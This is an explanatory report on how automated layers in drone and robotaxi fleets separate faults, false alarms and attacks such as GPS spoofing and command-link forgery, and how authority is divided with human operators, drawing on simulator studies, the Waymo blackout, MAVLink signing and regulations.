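Frequent checks would catch a false position early but take the operator away from other work. Elfar and colleagues wrote software that plans a drone's route and its position checks together, with a limit on the number of checks. It models the flight as a game in which the drone and its operator play against an attacker.

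The map is a 10-by-10 grid. To avoid detection, the attacker can turn each move by at most one compass point, so a drone that reports flying north may be flying north-west, north or north-east. These errors add up, so after six reported moves north, the drone could be up to six squares east or west of its reported position.

The planner needs to know how likely the operator is to give the right answer at each pair of places. The researchers showed people 100 pairs of locations and asked how similar they looked, then trained a model to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. If the predicted similarity is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner uses:

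- P(correct) = s, if the drone is where it reports.
- P(correct) = 1 − s, if it is somewhere else.

For example, if the true and reported places have a similarity of 0.3, the operator has a 70% chance of noticing that they differ. The planner favors routes where an attack would lead the drone to places that look different from the map.

The plan cannot depend on the attacker's actions, because the drone has no information about them. The software chooses a series of moves for the drone, works out every deviation the attacker could have added, and then calculates the chance that the check at the end will be correct. It repeats this for different intervals between checks and discards routes that could lead into a danger zone.

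In the researchers' example, waiting longer before the first check reduced the accuracy the plan could guarantee. A first check after six moves was a good compromise because it added relatively little distance to the route. The operator had to make more than four checks in total for the plan to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack.

Planning for six moves took just over six minutes on a desktop computer, and eight moves took about an hour and a half, so the method is better suited to preparing before a flight than to responding to an active alarm. The planner also does not account for the operator's skill or current workload, although it is partly meant to protect operators from overload.

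A small follow-up test suggests that time pressure affects people's answers. Participants saw a target location and had to pick which of two other pictures looked less like it. One group said they had no time to inspect the lower picture and mostly chose the upper one. Their answers showed no significant preference between the planner's safest route and the shortest one. A second group felt they had enough time, and judged that the places an attacker could reach from the safest route were easier to tell from the target. An operator with too little time may still give an answer, so the layer should not give a hurried answer the same weight as a considered one.

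### How pilots responded to false signals

Airline pilots train regularly for equipment faults, so they are a good group for testing whether that training also helps against attacks. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 through three simulated attacks. One created false aircraft on the collision-avoidance system, another set off a terrain alarm close to landing, and the third shifted the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway.

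| Attack | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| False terrain alarm | 20 pilots broke off the landing; 10 landed | 12 switched the alarm system off |
| False collision alerts | 29 followed the instructions to climb or descend while full alerts were on | 15 reduced the system to traffic warnings; 11 switched it off |
| False landing beam | 26 broke off the landing; 4 landed | Most changed to another way of approaching the runway |

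Across the terrain and collision scenarios, pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 23 of 60 flights, or 38%.

The terrain alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground. Most of the pilots who climbed away said the climb was an automatic response that their procedures required. Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five said good weather let them ignore it. This attack caused the least disruption of the three because pilots identified it quickly and were sure where they were.

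The collision alerts caused more trouble. Pilots followed an average of 4.5 instructions before reducing the system's sensitivity. Six made extra avoidance manoeuvres of their own, and two flew back to the airport they had left. Most eventually realised the other aircraft were not real. Some noticed that air traffic control could not see these aircraft, and some said they would normally receive at most one such instruction a year. But they had no checklist for false collision alerts, so they had to invent a response while the alerts continued. Twenty-eight of the 30 felt the attack had made the flight less safe.

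The false landing beam set off no alarm. It led the aircraft along a path 107 metres too high, and the pilots who broke off the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. Many recognised the problem only when they could see the lights beside the runway. Nine then used satellite navigation, eight kept using the landing system's sideways guidance, six landed by eye, two relied on radar guidance from controllers and one used a radio beacon. Any of these could work, but a different attack might also have affected satellite navigation.

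All the pilots completed their flights without a major incident. Smith and colleagues conclude that existing fault training partly prepares pilots for attacks, and that crews should handle faults and attacks in much the same way in flight. That is sensible for the first few minutes, when a pilot mainly needs to stop relying on the affected system. Whether the cause was a fault or an attack matters later, when someone has to decide whether to repair the aircraft or warn others in the area.

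The pilots were probably more suspicious than usual because they knew the experiment concerned cyberattacks, though not which ones or when they would happen. They also flew without a second pilot, who might have noticed a problem sooner or shared the work.

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, studied 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna. The pilots received false data in three scenarios, with no alarm to warn them. The data led them towards the wrong airport in one scenario and the wrong runway in another. In the third, their displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

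The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. Beginners took 52.3 seconds, those with a private licence or instrument rating took 46.9, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42.0. The paper reports a highly significant effect of experience, but the critical value it uses for the test does not fit three groups and 30 pilots. Even the fastest group would have been too slow for the drone in the power-line corridor, which leaves its 50-metre margin after 25 seconds.

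All the students appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed. The researchers attribute this to a lack of awareness of spoofing, but it was a reasonable guess. Two of the scenarios changed the indicated airspeed, which an aircraft measures from air pressure, so counterfeit satellite signals would not normally affect it. More worryingly, students of every level then tended to look for evidence that supported their first explanation. A single researcher judged this from the students' behaviour, without a validated test, so the finding is tentative.

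More experienced students were more likely to use the radio when they were unsure. The simulation left out air traffic control and all backup navigation, which could have helped the students diagnose the problem correctly. A drone fleet operator should also have someone to call, such as a colleague at the site or another company that flies nearby.

### How false alarms wear down the response

The Oxford terrain scenario shows how quickly people can stop obeying an alarm. On the first approach, 20 of 30 pilots broke off the landing. On the second approach, only one of those 20 did so again. Of the other 19, 11 had switched the system off and eight landed while the same alarm sounded. In the collision scenario, one pilot compared the repeated alerts to "crying wolf".

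Ignoring the second alarm was right in this case, because the pilots had checked their position and the ground was flat. Several said they would have been more careful in bad weather or near mountains. But a pilot who has switched off the terrain system will get no warning of a real hillside later in the flight. None of the 12 who switched it off said they would trust it again on that flight.

An operator of the invented fleet would have even more reason to ignore alarms. If all of the roughly 14 daily false alarms reached the control room, an operator who answered "false alarm" every time would be right about 97% of the time but would miss every attack. Even with the persistence check, only about one escalation in 70 would be an attack, and in the months between attacks the operator could easily come to assume that every real problem is a fault.

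Training with simulated attacks could help operators remember that an attack is possible, and 28 of the 30 Oxford pilots thought such training would be valuable. Some also warned that it could teach pilots to distrust systems that are working properly. A good exercise would therefore mix attacks with faults and false alarms, and require the operator to check the evidence each time.

In the collision scenario, 15 pilots ended the flight on a lower setting that still warned them about nearby traffic. Without that setting, some of them might have switched the whole system off. A drone operator should similarly be able to silence one alarm on one drone for a limited time, while the monitor keeps recording and can still trigger a holding action.

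ASTM's runtime-assurance standard gives no figure for an acceptable false-alarm rate, but a fleet company can calculate a ceiling from how long its operators take to handle alarms. Suppose two operators each take an average of 4 minutes per alarm, so together they can handle 30 an hour. If alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely, queueing theory gives the average wait as 4ρ²/(1 − ρ²) minutes, where ρ is the fraction of time the operators are busy.

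| Alarms per hour | Time operators are busy | Average wait before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2 seconds |
| 15 | 50% | 1.3 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 7 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 17 minutes |

As alarms become more frequent, the wait for an answer grows slowly at first and then very fast. A company that wants an answer within a minute or two should keep the rate below about 15 alarms an hour, although its operators could in theory handle twice as many. The limit should be lower if they have other duties or if each false alarm makes them trust the next one less. The formula also assumes that alarms are unrelated, so it fails when one event sets off many of them.

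### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo's taxis on 20 December 2025. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but their requests for confirmation eventually came faster than the remote staff could answer them.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and answers began to take longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or return them to its depots, some of which had also lost power.

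Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

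SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it has probably mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that one ambulance was 40 minutes late and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. City officials had trouble reaching the company, and one response took almost an hour. They finally made contact after the mayor called personally, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

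According to the same report, the cars lost contact with the company because 5G mobile service failed. Waymo does not mention this in its filing and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Some cars may have lost their connection, but a surge of requests could have reached the staff only if many others were still online.

At the city hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number for February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each person on duty. That may be enough staff when requests are rare and unrelated. Outsiders can't easily check this, because all seven companies that answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their staff assist the cars.

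Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that handling the queue poorly can make a staff shortage worse. A car that waits in the road slows the traffic around it, which can delay other cars and lead to more requests. Missy Cummings, who worked on the Duke experiments, says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help, but a company would need a great many to answer every car separately in an event of this size.

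Waymo's main changes instead reduce the number of questions its cars ask. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo also told the city that it had created a triage system and given its emergency-hotline staff more training.

California regulators also require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a state law taking effect in July 2028 will require manufacturers to have technicians who can attend incidents in person and to notify local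 governments when a whole system fails.

Waymo's own changes did not prevent another jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. The city's mayor then asked the state for tougher rules and cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A crowd of more than 100,000 people caused this jam, rather than a power cut, so a feature that marks blackouts would have helped little.

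### Fifty alarms and two operators

Running out of power while waiting for an operator is worse for a drone than for a car. Suppose radio interference makes all 50 drones in the invented fleet flag their positions at once. Each has 20 minutes of battery left, and two operators need 4 minutes for each case.

At four minutes per case, each operator can finish five cases in 20 minutes, so the two together handle 10. The other 40 drones run out of power before anyone decides what they should do. At this pace, the last drone would wait 100 minutes for a decision. To handle all 50 in time, the company would need 10 operators, or two who could each decide a case in 48 seconds.

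Ten is optimistic because a drone also needs power to carry out the decision. If it must keep 2 minutes of power for landing, the operators have 18 minutes and can finish only four cases each, or eight in all.

On an ordinary day, the same two operators would seem more than enough. Even if all 14 false alarms reached them, between them they would need less than an hour to handle them. A company that sets its staffing by the daily average would discover that it has too few operators only during a common-cause event.

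The order of the queue also matters. Suppose an operator needs 4 minutes per case and has three cases with deadlines in 20, 9 and 5 minutes. If the operator takes them in that order, the third answer comes after 12 minutes, which is 7 minutes late. If the operator starts with the nearest deadline, all three answers are in time.

When there are too many cases for anyone to finish, the layer should put first those in which an answer could prevent the most harm and can still arrive in time. Sorting by the nearest deadline is no longer enough, because a drone with an almost flat battery that can land safely by itself in an empty field could come ahead of a drone above a motorway, which needs the operator more.

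The software should also merge repeated requests from the same drone. If it treated every request as new, and each of the 40 waiting drones asked again every 5 minutes, the queue would gain 480 entries an hour, while the two operators can close only 30 an hour.

### Grouping alarms that share a cause

Most of the 50 cases in this example have the same answer, so the operators waste time investigating each one. The layer's first question should be whether the alarms have a common cause.

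Alarms that arrive close together are strong evidence of a shared cause. If all 50 drones fly during the same 8 hours, the fleet's 14.4 daily false alarms arrive on average once every 33 minutes. If the false alarms were independent, three drones would raise them within the same minute about once every five months, and four would do so about once in 40 years. Real false alarms are not fully independent, because weather or reflections can affect several drones, but alarms raised this way also share a cause. A rule that opens a group when four drones raise alarms within a minute would therefore seldom group unrelated cases.

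The layer can then group the alarms by location, software version, hardware batch and symptom. Suppose 45 of the 50 drones show the same sudden rise in signal power. One operator examines those 45 as a single case while the other starts on the remaining five. Together they have six cases instead of 50 and finish in 12 minutes, which leaves every drone 8 minutes of battery.

The exceptions need separate attention because a large event can hide a small one. A drone with a broken motor may be in the same area as the interference, and an intruder might act then because an extra alarm would attract little notice. The layer should remove a drone from the group if its evidence stops matching the group's, for example if its software fails an integrity check or its position error continues after the others have recovered.

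Marking a whole region has a similar risk. Waymo's blackout marker makes cars send fewer requests for help, which helps only if the power is out. A mistaken or false marker could suppress useful requests across a city. Markers should expire after a set time, and each car should still request help if its sensor data does not match the marker.

The operator can decide the cause once for all the machines, then let the software release them in a safe order rather than give them all the same command. If all 50 drones returned home together, they could collide, as investigators feared in the case of the Melbourne light show.

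### What an escalation should contain

Each escalation should give the operator the evidence, the rival causes, a deadline and the default action, which is what the drone will do if nobody answers. For a single drone in the power-line corridor, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The satellite position has moved 10 metres sideways in 5 seconds. The inertial and camera estimates agree with each other but not with it. No data from nearby drones. |
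| Rival causes | Receiver fault, 72%. False alarm, 27%. Counterfeit signals, 1%. A match with nearby drones would favour counterfeit signals. |
| Question | Is the power line directly below the drone in the camera view? |
| Deadline | 6 minutes |
| Default action | Land straight down, using the camera and distance sensor |

The evidence should state which information is missing. An operator who sees no mention of nearby drones may assume they are flying normally when the layer has lost contact with them. The evidence should also pair the drone's reported position with a measurement that does not depend on the satellite receiver, because the map alone would show a spoofed drone where the attacker wants it to appear.

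The message lists rival causes because people tend to settle on the first explanation. The student pilots all began by suspecting instrument failure, and a message that said only "receiver fault" would encourage the same assumption. Naming the observation that would distinguish the causes helps the operator know what to look for next.

It may be better to ask operators the question before showing them the percentages. If they already know that the layer rates a fault as most likely, they may interpret an unclear picture to fit. Their answer would then partly repeat the layer's estimate, and the layer would count the same evidence twice. When time is very short, showing everything at once may still be better.

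The deadline should be the latest moment at which the default action can still succeed. Here the drone has 18 minutes of battery, but the drift in its position estimate will use up the remaining 40 metres of the corridor about 6 minutes 40 seconds after the drift began. Subtracting 30 seconds for the landing and a few seconds for detection and transmission leaves about 6 minutes. A display that showed only the battery time would overstate the time available by a factor of three.

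Network delay matters much less for this kind of decision. Senator Markey's office found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. Delays this long can be critical for someone steering a car remotely, but they are negligible beside a 4-minute investigation or a long queue.

The default action when no operator answers must be acceptable even if many machines take it at once. Dozens of taxis waiting at a junction can block an ambulance, even though one would only be a nuisance. The default must also be safe under attack, because an attacker who can flood the operators with alarms can ensure that nobody answers in time. If drones return home by satellite navigation by default, and the attacker is also faking the satellite signals, the flood of alarms would send the whole fleet wherever those signals lead. Landing by camera avoids this problem, but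 someone still has to collect the drones.

Finally, the layer has to allow for wrong answers. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. In the Duke experiments, about one answer in six was wrong. The layer should therefore weigh an operator's answer against the other evidence and ask for a second look when the two conflict. If the operator in the corridor replies that the line is directly below, but the camera software still measures a 10-metre offset, the drone should keep holding while a colleague checks the picture.

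## Protecting the operator's commands and authority

An order that appears to come from the operator can also be harmful because somebody else sent it, or because somebody changed what the operator saw. The drone may be working properly, with sensors that agree and software that passes attestation, while the problem lies in the command link, the operator's screen or the operator's account.

An outsider with access to the command link can insert, alter or repeat commands, which leaves a mismatch between the drone's log and the ground station's. A compromised screen is harder to detect. If it shows the drone in the wrong place, the operator may give a dangerous order in good faith, and both logs will record that order correctly. Only a source outside the station, such as a colleague at the site, would reveal the error.

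A stolen account may leave no mismatch. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the virus that recorded drone pilots' keystrokes at Creech Air Force Base spread on removable drives, which let it cross the barrier between classified and public networks. It survived repeated attempts to remove it. Such a program could record passwords as well as flight commands.

Accidents can produce the same symptoms as attacks. Radio noise corrupts messages, displays freeze, and operators select the wrong drone or fail to select one, as the pilot of the Melbourne light show did.

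### What a signed command proves

Command authentication checks three things: who sent a command (identity), whether anyone changed it on the way (integrity) and whether it is new rather than a repeat (freshness). MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how the widely used drone protocol does this. The drone and the ground station hold the same 32-byte secret key. For each message, the sender calculates

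signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and + means joining the pieces end to end. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. An intruder without the key who guessed signatures at random, 1,000 times a second, would need about 8,900 years on average to find a valid one.

The timestamp helps the drone detect replayed messages. It counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and must rise with every message. The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. For example, it would reject a recording of yesterday's order to land on both grounds.

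A one-minute expiry time can be too long for a drone in flight. If a fault or an attacker delays every message by 50 seconds, the drone still accepts them, but at 10 metres per second it has flown 500 metres since the operator sent each one. Orders that depend on the drone's position should therefore expire sooner.

A failed check does not prove forgery either. MAVLink's documentation lists bad configuration, transport failure and protocol failure, as well as hostile manipulation, as causes of malformed signed messages. A wrong time can also make the check fail. A drone without its own clock can take the time from satellites, and if its receiver reports a time far in the future, the drone could reject genuine orders as out of date. The ground station can recover by adopting the later time from the drone's signed messages, but only if those messages arrive. Until then, the adjudication layer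 might misclassify a satellite problem as an attack on the command link.

Signing is off by default in PX4, the drone autopilot, and turning it on has no effect until someone installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* notes that signing does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them. The autopilot always accepts three kinds of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because they may come from equipment that cannot sign. This is reasonable for safety, but the layer should not treat those warnings as authenticated. Freshness checks can also be weaker after a restart, because most users switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, which usually returns the stored timestamp to its value from when someone last set the key.

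A valid signature proves only that the sender had the key. If all 50 drones in the invented fleet shared one key, anyone who extracted it from a lost drone could command the other 49, so each drone should have its own. The key also identifies a ground station rather than a person. A login links the station to an operator's account, but it cannot show that the operator is the person using the account, has seen accurate information or means well.

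### Asking again, or asking someone else

Confirmation over a second channel can catch orders that the operator never gave. When the drone receives an order, it sends a copy over a different network to a separate device, such as a phone with its own login. The phone might show "Drone 17 will descend to 10 metres here" beside a map, and the drone waits until the operator accepts. An intruder who controls only the ground station, or who has only the operator's password, cannot complete this step.

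Two-person approval requires a colleague with a separate account to agree. It also protects against a hostile or careless operator, but it adds little if both people rely on the same false map. The delays below are assumptions for the invented company.

| Check | Extra delay | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Well under a second | Forged, altered or repeated messages | Any order from a compromised station or stolen account |
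| Second channel | 15 seconds | Orders the operator did not give | An operator who is mistaken, deceived or hostile |
| Second person | 45 seconds, plus any wait | Mistakes or misuse by one person | Two people misled by the same information |

In the power-line corridor, detection and confirmation would take 20 of the 25 seconds available, leaving the operator 5 seconds to think even with no delay on the link. A second person's approval would come too late. Both checks are therefore better suited to orders given once a drone is holding safely.

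Neither check should apply to an order to stop. If stopping a drone required two people, one could not stop it while the other was away from the desk.

### Who may decide what

The company can assign authority based on whether an action can be undone and how long the drone has before harm occurs. The table shows one possible way to divide that authority in the invented fleet.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Time available | The layer's authority |
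|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, hover or stop using a suspect sensor | Yes, immediately | Seconds | May act alone |
| Fly to a prepared landing site | Yes, but the mission is lost | Minutes | May act unless an operator stops it |
| Suspend an operator's account | Yes, but command is interrupted | Minutes | May act unless a second operator stops it |
| Resume a mission after a suspected attack | Only partly, if the attack continues | Until the battery runs low | Needs one person's approval |
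| Land on unprepared ground | Often not | Minutes | Needs one person's approval |
| Release a parachute | No | Seconds | May act alone, under conditions approved before the flight |
| Erase and reinstall a drone's software | No, and evidence may be lost | Hours | Needs two people's approval |

Permission to act "unless stopped" gives people real control only if the warning leaves them enough time to respond. A 10-second countdown is too short for an operator who needs 30 seconds to decide. Military writers call similar arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories. How much control people have depends on the system's design, how they deploy it and whether an operator can intervene before it acts.

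Suspending an account needs particular care because an attacker could deliberately trigger a suspension to lock out the real operator. The layer should never be able to suspend the last working account.

The parachute is the most difficult entry because its release is irreversible and there is no time to ask the operator. The operator therefore has to approve the release before take-off, under a precise condition such as "falling, with no response from the motors". The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* makes a similar argument about software that allocates satellite services in a crisis. The software acts in milliseconds on rules that people wrote months earlier, so people exercise their authority by writing those rules. The article also calls for a named person who can order or override such a decision and be accountable for it.

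### An authenticated order that looks wrong

Suppose an inspection drone receives a correctly signed order from a valid account to leave its route and fly three kilometres towards a town. An intruder may have stolen the account, or the operator may have clicked on the wrong drone. Or the police may have phoned for help with a search, in which case the order is genuine and urgent. The drone's sensors cannot show which explanation is right.

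The case for letting the layer refuse commands is that authentication fails completely once someone steals the credentials, and a refusal may then be the only protection left. Engineers already let machines override operators in some settings. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. It seldom conflicts with the pilot's intentions because it intervenes only in very narrow circumstances and pilots don't normally intend to crash.

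The argument for obedience is that people often know things the layer has no data about. A layer that can refuse orders is also a new target, because an attacker who can make genuine orders look suspicious can take command away from the operator without stealing anything. Refusal also blurs responsibility, because an operator cannot fairly be held responsible for a drone that did not follow orders.

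A refusal rule that only the manufacturer could change might also conflict with US military policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Limits that the armed forces set for themselves would fit this policy more easily.

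In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue that a person should make the lethal decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person. His example is also a reason to avoid relying on a machine to refuse mistaken orders. Every report he had supported the order, so a refusal layer using the same reports would probably have allowed it.

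For the invented fleet, whether to block suspicious orders depends heavily on how often they are genuine. If operators give 2,000 orders a day and one genuine order in a thousand looks wrong, the fleet will receive 3,650 suspicious but genuine orders in five years. Suppose a stolen account produces one hostile order in the same period. Blocking every suspicious order is then worthwhile only if obeying the hostile one would do more than 3,650 times as much harm as blocking a genuine one. Confirming suspicious orders over a second channel would take only about 30 seconds a day in total.

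An order to fly into a crowd could be harmful enough to justify a block, while an order to photograph the wrong pylon could not. This supports a compromise in which the layer enforces a few narrow limits that people agreed in advance, and otherwise asks for confirmation and then obeys. For an inspection drone, the limits might be:

- no stopping the motors in the air
- no flight over a crowd
- no flight beyond the permitted area.

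The order to fly to the town would cross the last limit. The layer should hold the drone and show the operator which limit applies and how to lift it. Two people could lift it for one flight, using hardware keys kept apart from the ground station. Nobody should be able to change the permanent limits from an ordinary operator's account.

People also need a way to stop the drone without going through the layer. A separate radio link to the backup controller would work even if an intruder controlled the ground station or the layer itself. The stop command must make the drone hover or land safely, since cutting the power would drop it. The company should test this link regularly, because an override can fail when people need it, as reportedly happened with Waymo's cars in July 2026.

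The compromise still fails in some cases. An intruder can do harm within the limits, and a lone operator on a night shift may be unable to lift a limit in a real emergency. A company that often works with the emergency services might reasonably let one person lift the boundary limit alone and accept the greater risk from a stolen key.

### What current rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, and designers must protect weapons against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it must end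 the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Like the holding actions in the authority table, stopping therefore needs no new permission.

Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so it would not apply to the inspection fleet. It also does not settle whether a weapon should carry out an authenticated order that looks wrong.

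The central phrase can be interpreted in many ways. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper describing "appropriate" as a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping an ambiguity from the 2012 version.

On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents, because the United States could lose access to allied bases as a result.

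Separate targeting guidance, approved in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also quotes a Pentagon official who said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice. Congress's watchdog surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

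Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

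These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Space Review states that the high-risk duties took full effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed that date. The Act also excludes purely military systems and largely leaves cars and drones to their own safety laws, so Article 14 is more useful to a drone company as a design guide than as a direct obligation.

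Since July 2024 the EU has required new cars to meet UN Regulation No. 155, under which manufacturers must manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and take measures to detect and prevent attacks. Its list of protections includes checking the authenticity and integrity of messages the vehicle receives. The regulation does not specify whether the vehicle should obey an authentic message that contains a dangerous order.

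ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), a university study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, found no established cybersecurity framework for civil drones in the United States. It argues that general frameworks are necessary but not sufficient, because so many attacks on drones work through sensors and radio links. The study offers a framework that matches types of attack, including replayed messages and false identities, with defences and tools. It is not official policy, and its researchers describe it as only a first step.

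## Testing the layer and investigating afterwards

Rules can require a company to install protections, but only tests can show whether its adjudication layer reaches the right verdicts. After a real incident, investigators have to establish the cause, partly so the company can correct the layer.

### Measuring the verdicts

The basic record of a test is a table that compares true causes with verdicts. This one covers 1,000 alarms in an invented test:

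| True cause | Verdict: false alarm | Verdict: fault | Verdict: attack | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (700) | 697 | 3 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Fault (295) | 2 | 293 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Attack (5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The layer is right in 990 cases, so its overall accuracy is 99%, yet it called every attack a fault. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would send the five attacked drones for repair and do nothing about the attackers. Averaging the three shares in the last column gives each cause equal weight, and the result, 66.3%, makes the failure obvious.

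Five attacks are too few to test the layer in any case, because a layer that misses 45% of attacks has about a 5% chance of recognising all five. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the layer would have to recognise 59 in a row. The invented fleet has about three attacks a year, so the company would have to stage them or wait about 20 years for that many.

"Undetermined" verdicts need a fourth column. If the layer had left the five attacks undetermined, its accuracy on the cases it decided would have risen to 99.5%, although it would still have recognised no attacks. Leaving them undetermined would have been an improvement, because a drone with an undetermined verdict keeps holding while people investigate. But a layer can improve its accuracy by leaving every hard case undetermined, so the company should record the undetermined rate separately for each cause.

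Time to verdict should be counted from the first abnormal measurement, because a slow monitor and a slow diagnosis both use up the time available. The share of cases settled before their deadline is more useful than the average time for settled cases, which can mislead because it leaves out cases the layer never settles. If a layer settles nine cases in 10 seconds each and never settles the tenth, that average is still 10 seconds.

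Measuring false alarms per operating hour allows comparisons between fleets of different sizes. The invented fleet's 14.4 false alarms a day come to one every 28 flight hours. The persistence check reduces that to about one every 2,800 hours. To confirm the lower rate with 95% confidence, the company would need more than 8,000 flight hours without a false alarm, which is three weeks of normal operation.

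Harm avoided is the hardest measure to estimate, because engineers have to run the same scenarios with the layer on and off. The estimate must also account for the harm the layer causes. Suppose that over 1,000 days the layer prevents 44 crashes, each as harmful as 50 needless landings, but lands a drone after every false alarm. It then prevents harm equal to 2,200 needless landings. With the persistence check it causes only 144 such landings, far less harm than it prevents, but without the check it causes 14,400, over six times the harm it prevents.

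### Designing a fair test

Each symptom in a test should appear with several causes. If every fault is a sudden jump and every attack is a slow drift, a layer that recognises only the shape of the error will get a perfect score, but it will later mistake a broken receiver that drifts for an attack.

A test also has to reproduce the supporting evidence that the real cause would produce. Dash and colleagues altered sensor readings in software, which is a reasonable way to test recovery. But this leaves the receiver's signal power unchanged, so a layer that checks the power would find no sign of a transmitter. Engineers can instead feed simulated satellite signals into the receiver through a cable, but this cannot test whether the layer can detect the direction signals come from.

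Bulusu's survey offers a way to look for gaps in a test plan. It classifies disturbances by three origins (accidental, hostile, or a mismatch between model and reality), six parts of the system and three kinds of effect, which gives 54 combinations. Some make little sense, but a team can mark which of the rest it has tested.

Some testers should play attackers who know the layer's rules and thresholds and can adapt after each attempt. The company can then measure the largest position error they cause before the layer reacts. Testing only a fixed set of position jumps would never reveal that a monitor misses slow drift. These testers should also try to provoke needless landings, since that may be all an attacker wants.

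Finally, the test needs operators working with their usual screens and workload. Unlike the pilots in the Oxford simulator, they should not be expecting an attack. In some trials, the layer should give them a wrong verdict. If they accept wrong verdicts as readily as right ones, their approval adds no protection. In at least one trial, the whole fleet should raise alarms at once.

### What UAV-SEAD can and cannot test

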